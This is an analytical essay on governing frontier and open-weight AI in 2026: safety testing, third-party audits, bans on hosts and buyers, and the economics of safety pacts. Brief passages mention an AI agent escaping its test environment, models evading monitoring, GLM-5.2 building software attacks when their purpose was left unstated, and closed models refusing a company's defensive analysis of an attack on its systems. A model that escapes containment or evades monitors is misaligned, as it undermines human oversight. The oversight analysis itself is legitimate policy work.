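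CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show why evaluators need to test behaviour as well as ask questions. The model refused most of 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on software without saying that the purpose was harmful. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place, so someone with the weights could get at least this much help from it.

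CAISI also looks for political bias. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese government's talking points when the model was asked in Chinese, and 7% when it was asked in English.

Kimi K3 was the only model whose test results came out before the planned release of its weights, and they came out four days before. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Four publicly available closed models had already finished the same simulated attack as Kimi K3, so tests of the leading models had given earlier warning of this ability. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and neither agency had the power to stop it.

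The two agencies chose models that looked likely to lead the open-weight field, which is reasonable with limited staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that all powerful models should be tested for safety, not only open ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Testing closed models this way would require developers' cooperation or a law.

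### Judging the leaders against one another

An evaluator that sees only one company's safety work has trouble judging whether that work is good. Regulators of local monopolies face a similar problem. If a regulator lets an electricity company charge whatever it spends to supply power, the company has no reason to save money, and the regulator cannot tell what the cost should be.

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed a solution in which the regulator sets each company's price from the costs of similar companies elsewhere. Suppose three companies supply power in separate towns at $10, $12 and $14 a unit, and each may charge the average cost of the other two. The first can charge $13 and makes $3 a unit, the second breaks even, and the third can charge only $11 and loses $3. Any company that cuts its costs keeps the whole saving, because its price depends only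 on the other companies' costs.

An AI evaluator can make the same kind of comparison without setting prices. For example, it could hide 100 fake sabotage attempts in the work of each developer's AI agents and count how many the developer notices. If two developers catch 90 and 85, a third that catches 50 cannot claim that nobody could do better. If the third were the only leader, the evaluator would not know whether 50 was a good result. Open-weight developers would be poor substitutes for other leaders, since they may do little monitoring of this kind.

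METR has begun to collect this sort of evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. The companies' answers are easier to compare because one evaluator studied all four over the same month.

Shleifer's method works badly if the companies agree to keep their costs high, or if they differ in ways the regulator cannot measure. The AI version has a further weakness, because leading developers train and monitor their models in similar ways. They could all miss the same problem, and a comparison would make them all look good. METR also has no equivalent of the regulator's power over prices, so a poor result can embarrass a developer but does not directly cost it money.

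### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of the August report, which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

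Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

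The access then improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

With deeper access, METR came to a more worrying view of AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from such research was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

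Readers cannot check most of the reasons for the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removals and publish its main conclusions freely, which is better than Anthropic having a veto, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement. Competition is partly responsible, because a company with close rivals has more reason to keep its research secret.

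*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published in September, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Amodei had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

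METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but much weaker evidence of what METR would do if a harsh finding threatened its access. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but the independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028 checks only compliance.

### Warning under the four structures

| Structure | Warning from tests of closed models | Comparing developers |
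|---|---|---|
| One dominant firm with a fringe | As long as the firm's lead, but only if it lets evaluators in | No equal to compare it with |
| Leading group with a fringe | About as long as the lag, if evaluators test every member | Possible, though rivals want more secrecy |
| Parity | None, because attackers already have the same abilities | Easy for the models, hard for what happens inside companies |
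| Separate national markets | Good at home, but little about models from abroad | No second leader at home |

A dominant firm might provide the longest buffer but the least reliable information about it. A group of leading firms provides a shorter buffer, but an evaluator that loses access to one firm can keep testing the others. The evaluator also has to watch all of them, because any of them could be the first to develop a dangerous ability.

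Under parity, an evaluator can give warning only by testing open-weight models before their developers publish them. Moonshot's service was available for a week before the Kimi K3 results came out, which was enough time for a few tests but not for much repair work.

Where national markets are separate, downloadable weights may be the best evidence one government has about another country's developers. If Beijing restricted the export of models, foreign attackers would lose access to new Chinese weights, but so would CAISI and AISI.

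## Acting on open-weight models through hosts, buyers and bans

Government testers in Britain and the United States could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights. A government that cannot license a foreign developer can still act against the developer's business, the website that distributes its weights, the cloud companies that run its model, or the firms that use it. American officials debated several such measures in July and August 2026.

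### The developer and the website

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department considered adding several Chinese AI developers in 2025. Its source expected that listing them would, in practice, cut off American access to their models.

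Z.ai's experience suggests that it would not. The company, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House select committee on China. Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and American companies still use its models. The list makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology but does not stop Americans from downloading the models it gives away.

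A government could also order a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model. That would make the model harder to find, but copies would remain. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot allows anyone to copy, modify and redistribute Kimi K3. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. People can also rename a modified copy, so an order would have to cover versions that nobody has identified. Pressure on Moonshot could have kept the weights private only during the 11 days between the model's launch and the weights' publication.

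### Hosts

A host can monitor requests, refuse some of them and ban customers, just as the developer of a closed model can. Axios reports that in 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

Few hosts could honestly give that guarantee. The House committees warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A small host would probably stop offering the models, while Amazon, Google or Microsoft could more easily take the risk. These three also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, so the rule could leave open models hosted mainly by companies with a stake in closed ones. A less drastic rule could require hosts to monitor the use of the most capable models for hacking, whatever country the models come from.

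Hosts are a useful point of control only if a few of them handle most of the traffic. Many companies host Kimi K3.1 Pro, but their shares are probably uneven, since Fireworks alone may handle a large part of the traffic. Reliable data are scarce, but a rule for the ten largest American hosts would plausibly cover most American business use.

A rule on hosts would do much less against a determined attacker, who could use a host outside the rule or run the model without one. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. An attacker can rent such a server, and cloud companies that rent out bare machines do not normally check what customers run on them. Rules on hosts would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to set up a model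 themselves.

### Buyers

Governments have the most control over their own purchases. From 30 June 2026, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026).

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two House members on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to stop using models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version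 of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, but neither was yet law.

Buyers may not know that they are using a Chinese model. Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House committees therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. The list would depend on suppliers' honesty, because inspectors would struggle to detect an omission, especially if a supplier had only trained its model on a Chinese model's answers.

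Rules against paying Chinese developers would miss much of the use of their models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told the committees that they had paid the developers nothing.

A ban on use might disrupt such companies less than they fear. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one would take six months. A ban would protect buyers from hidden faults in the models and from depending on a foreign supplier, but it would not stop criminals from using the same models. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

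### The debate after Kimi K3

The Trump administration had dropped its 2025 proposals because some officials feared that regulation would stifle innovation. Some of those officials had left by the time Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the administration began to consider restrictions again. According to *New York Times* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, limits on federal agencies and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

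That day, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the early signatories, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

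The signatories argued that open models reduce costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many people look for faults. They acknowledged that a developer cannot control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

Hugging Face had just given them an example. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines instead (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). One was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else can switch off. It is weaker evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers, since closed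 developers could also solve the problem by approving known defenders in advance.

The House committees later argued for restrictions by comparing Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees also said that removing a published model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

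Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with both sides. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he also doubted that wide access favours defenders. He argued that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build.

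The administration then chose a voluntary testing scheme that covers only closed models. Companies submit models before release, and the scheme's text rules out using it to restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Brew suggests that one reason for excluding open models is that users can remove their safeguards after any review.

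The White House never clearly ruled out a ban. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was still considering one in late August, although Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the House committees called for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, which is well short of a general ban.

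### How leaders can gain from a rule

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Two economic theories explain why they might want this.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a dominant firm can profit from a cost increase across its whole industry if the fringe suffers more. In the first dominant-firm example, the fringe sells P − 20 units, and the leader charges $40 and earns $800. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the cost of each fringe unit, so that the fringe sells only P − 30. The leader's residual demand becomes

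(100 − P) − (P − 30) = 130 − 2P

The leader's best price rises to $42.50, at which it sells 45 units and earns about $1,013. The fringe's profit falls from $200 to about $78. The leader would still come out ahead if the rule also raised its own unit cost by up to $5, because it could now sell its original 40 units at $45. The rule costs the leader less than a price war, in which it has to lose money before it can gain.

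The gain depends on how close the fringe is. In the example where hosts can sell any amount at $30, suppose a liability rule raises their cost to $40.

| Extra value buyers see in the leader's answers | Leader's price before and after the rule | Leader's profit before and after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (parity) | $30, then $40 | $700, then $1,200 |
| $15 a unit | $45, then $55 | $1,375, then $1,575 |
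| $40 a unit | $60, then $60 | $1,600, then $1,600 |

If the leader is far ahead, it already charges the monopoly price and gains nothing from burdening the hosts. At parity, the rule adds $500 to its profit. If two leaders undercut each other, the gain is smaller, because their rivalry already keeps prices down.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains how companies get rules like this. A few producers with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of buyers who each lose a little, so regulation often serves the industry. Economists call this regulatory capture. Stigler noted that producers try to suppress substitutes, as butter makers did with margarine.

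Open-weight models are a substitute for closed ones, so the theory gives some support to Sacks's charge. But the other side also had a large financial interest. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, Microsoft sells access to open models, and more than a dozen hosts signed the letter. The 2026 debate was between two well-organised industries, and the one that profits from open models won the first round.

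### What the leading companies asked for

OpenAI's record fits the charge better than its signature on the letter suggests. In March 2025 it proposed that countries closely allied with the United States ban Chinese models that create privacy and security risks. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals in 2026. On 23 July, when journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose one, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI told the *Times* that progress in Chinese models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

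Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. This is compatible with the *Times* report, because he openly supports tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, which would also hold back Chinese developers. His stated reason is that an authoritarian government could use a stronger model for military superiority or repression, whether or not its developer published the weights.

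He also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. The tests could be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. This extra difficulty would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk. In 2025 Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which spares small developers its strictest duties, and this is some evidence against the charge that it wants rules to burden small rivals.

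It is better to judge a rule by whether it reduces the risk its supporters describe than by a company's motive for supporting it, since a company can profit from a rule that also improves safety. A ban on business use does little to prevent misuse, while testing before release at least applies while the developer still has sole control of the weights.

### Where this lever matters

| Structure | What rules on hosts and buyers can do | What closed leaders gain from them |
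|---|---|---|
| Dominant firm far ahead of its fringe | Little, because open models lack the most dangerous abilities | Almost nothing |
| Leading group with a fringe months behind | Monitor most business use of new open models, and slow down unskilled attackers | Something, unless the leaders undercut one another |
| Parity | The most, because hosts then run models as dangerous as the leaders' | The most |
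| Separate national markets | Control hosts and buyers at home, but not copies that cross the border | Protection from foreign rivals |

The safety case for regulating hosts would therefore be strongest when the leading companies have the most commercial reason to ask for such regulation. When open-weight models match the leaders' models, an outside body rather than the leaders should probably set the requirements, and those requirements should apply equally to a company that hosts its own closed model.

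A ban on Chinese models would also push the United States towards a separate national market. By Raschka's measure in early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo trailed the leaders by almost twice as long as the best Chinese open model did. A ban would therefore have nearly doubled the lag for American businesses that obeyed it, while attackers could have kept using the Chinese model.

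## Safety agreements among the leaders with others outside

The leading developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for something like this, and both companies argued that a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Economists know this problem from price cartels, in which competitors agree to sell less so that the price rises. A company outside the cartel gets the higher price and can sell as much as it likes.

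### Who stays in a cartel

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies this problem using the dominant-firm model. Some firms in an industry form a cartel and choose a price together, as a single dominant firm would, and the others become the fringe. The cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining.

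In a version of their example, ten identical firms each face a cost of q²/2 dollars for making q units, so a fringe firm sells P units when the price is P dollars. Buyers want 10 × (100 − P) units at that price. A cartel of k firms maximizes its profit by charging 20,000/(400 − k²) dollars.

| Members | Price | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | | $1,250 |
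| 2 | $50.51 | $1,263 | $1,275 |
| 3 | $51.15 | $1,279 | $1,308 |
| 4 | $52.08 | $1,302 | $1,356 |
| 10 | $66.67 | $1,667 | |

Outsiders always earn more than members. A member of a four-firm cartel earns $1,302 but could earn $1,308 by leaving while the other three stay, so it leaves. A member of a three-firm cartel would lose by leaving, because the drop in price would outweigh its gain from selling more. In this example, three is the only stable size, even with a hundred firms in the industry. All ten firms would do better in a cartel of ten than with the stable cartel of three, which raises the price by only $1.15.

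A firm that leaves a cartel affects the price only when there are few firms. In an industry of countless tiny firms, one firm's departure would not move the price, and d'Aspremont and colleagues show that no cartel would last.

### The same test for restraint

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett applied the test to environmental treaties, where each country pays for its own pollution cuts and all countries benefit from the cleaner air. AI developers that delay a risky model or pay for a safeguard are in a similar position.

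Suppose N parties each choose an amount of restraint. Every unit, whoever supplies it, is worth b to every party, and q units cost the party that supplies them c × q²/2. An outsider thinks only of its own benefit and stops at b/c units. The k members count the benefit to all of them, so each supplies k × b/c. If b and c are both 1, total restraint is k² + N − k, and the payoffs are:

member: N − k + k²/2

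outsider: N − k + k² − 1/2

A member who leaves becomes an outsider facing k − 1 members. Staying pays only if

N − k + k²/2 ≥ N − (k − 1) + (k − 1)² − 1/2

N cancels out, leaving k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. No agreement with more than three members is stable, however many parties there are. If one of four members leaves, it saves 7.5 in costs and loses 6 in benefits. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 4, so each member is only just willing to stay.

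Ten parties without an agreement supply 10 units of restraint in total. A three-member agreement raises the total to 16, and an agreement among all ten would raise it to 100. So agreements tend to be small when a large one would do the most good.

The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that a member that leaves expects the others to carry on. If its departure ended the agreement, a member of a four-party agreement among ten would earn 9.5 instead of 14, so it would rather stay. But the other three would earn 11.5 by continuing and 9.5 by giving up, so their threat to give up is hard to believe. Kamijo and Nakanishi find that fairly large cartels can last if firms look ahead and the cartel can vary its prices to influence outsiders. In Posada's model, where firms sell different products, outsiders do not necessarily profit at the members' expense.

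Barrett's model also assumes that benefits rise steadily with each unit of restraint, which might not be true of some AI accidents. If one careless developer can cause the disaster by itself, its departure makes the others' restraint nearly useless, so it loses much more by leaving than a country in Barrett's model does. But developers, unlike Barrett's countries, compete for customers, so one that broke a joint pause could take business from everyone who kept to it.

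### Leaders inside, followers outside

If only three developers can build the most dangerous models, N is three and the agreement can cover all of them. Each party's payoff then rises from 2.5 to 4.5. A full agreement is harder to sustain with four leaders, because each member gets 8 but any one of them could get 9.5 by leaving. That gain is small enough that reputation or pressure from employees might keep members in.

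Followers change how much the agreement achieves. Suppose they undo half of the leaders' restraint, for instance by supplying the missing ability to the same customers. Restraint then benefits the leaders half as much, so they hold back half as much, and the followers undo half of that. The agreement achieves a quarter of what it would without followers. If followers instead depend on the leaders' answers, and each month of restraint also delays them by half a month, the agreement is 2.25 times as effective as it would be without followers, because the leaders hold back 1.5 times as much and each month of restraint has 1.5 times the effect.

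The evidence on distillation puts open-weight developers somewhere between these cases, so an agreed ceiling on ability would probably last longer than the usual lag of several months, but not indefinitely. Once followers reached the ceiling, they would have to join for the agreement to hold, which would increase its membership from three to about a dozen.

### The proposals of late 2026

Dario Amodei opened the debate on 12 September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, and asked for an exception to antitrust rules so that developers could slow down together. Anthropic has made no general promise to slow down on its own.

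*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. The companies did not agree to slow down, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

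In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment.

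Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, someone to check compliance, or a penalty for developers that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called their post a fancy way of announcing that there are no limits. That is harsh criticism of an opening offer, but a pact without a checker or a penalty depends on every member wanting to stay, and Barrett's result suggests that this works only for very small groups.

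### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

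Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of chips. Perplexity has a big advantage over a limit on computing power because it reflects those gains. Measuring perplexity also requires no list of exam questions that a developer could train on.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss describes a model after pre-training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures Kaplan used:

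| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the loss values.

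OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from later training. Perplexity has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have then. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is a useful measure.

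Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about but harder to turn into a single number, so members of a pact could argue for months over whether someone had crossed a threshold. An agreement may hold up better if it relies on a crude number that everyone can check, such as perplexity, than on a better measure that nobody can verify. A sensible pact would probably use perplexity to trigger the other tests.

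Checking also means revealing secrets. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's review of its research for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor key figures. If the same evaluators worked at every member of a pact, they could see each company's numbers and announce only whether the company was below the limit.

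### When a safety pact is a cartel

An agreement to slow down could be very profitable for its members. In the earlier example of competition through quality, four developers share a $100 billion market, and each spends $6.25 billion a year on development, which is all it earns before that expense. If they agreed to spend $1 billion each, their sales would stay the same and each would keep $5.25 billion, but buyers would get worse models. The profits would attract newcomers, since the market has room for ten firms at that budget, but a costly licensing rule could keep them out.

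Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a joint slowdown.

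In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety is hard to include in that comparison because it is not itself a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The justices would not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful as a defence.

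Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They allege that the companies had already agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public calls for a pact are weak evidence that one exists, but company lawyers have reason to worry because a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damages.

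Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the problem because each developer would adopt the limits individually. A company may restrict its own models without breaking the law on agreements, but because no agreement binds it, it may also drop the restriction whenever it likes.

A panel of antitrust experts discussed the issue in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their plan, though customers could still sue. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already do more joint safety work legally than the debate over a waiver implies. Sharing test methods or warning one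 another about attacks is much safer legally than agreeing to hold back a product. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would protect the sharing of information about threats, according to Mills, but a joint slowdown would go much further than that.

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, even though they had not fixed prices, for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

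The same article allows an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve a pact among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient machines, and counted the environmental gains in its favour. AI developers could make a similar argument for a pact to withhold dangerous models. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance. The leading developers' large share of the market would count against them.

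A government could solve most of these problems by imposing the limit itself. Developers would then need no agreement with one another, and none could opt out. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule, even if Ferguson is suspicious of their motives.

### Who would have to agree

A dominant firm well ahead of its fringe can slow down when it wants to, without a pact or an antitrust exemption. It is hard to make sure that it does, and without a pact there are no other members to expose it if it quietly speeds up again.

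A pact among a leading group like the one in 2026 could work but would leave little room for error. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone would fit Barrett's limit of three members. Adding SpaceXAI, Meta or another close competitor would make the pact more useful but also give each member more reason to leave. The companies would need legal protection and a shared evaluator, and open-weight developers would probably gain customers during any long pause.

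Under parity, the pact would have to include open-weight developers from the start. That would mean ten or more parties, well beyond Barrett's limit, and restraint by only three of them would achieve little. A law covering all of them would be more realistic, if one government could enforce it.

With separate national markets, governments would have to make the agreement, as they do with the treaties Barrett studied. An agreement between two countries is promising because, in the example, each gets 2 by keeping to it and 1.5 by leaving. Each government could then bind its own developers by law, without an antitrust exemption. It would still have to find out whether the other side was complying, which it could not do from released weights alone.
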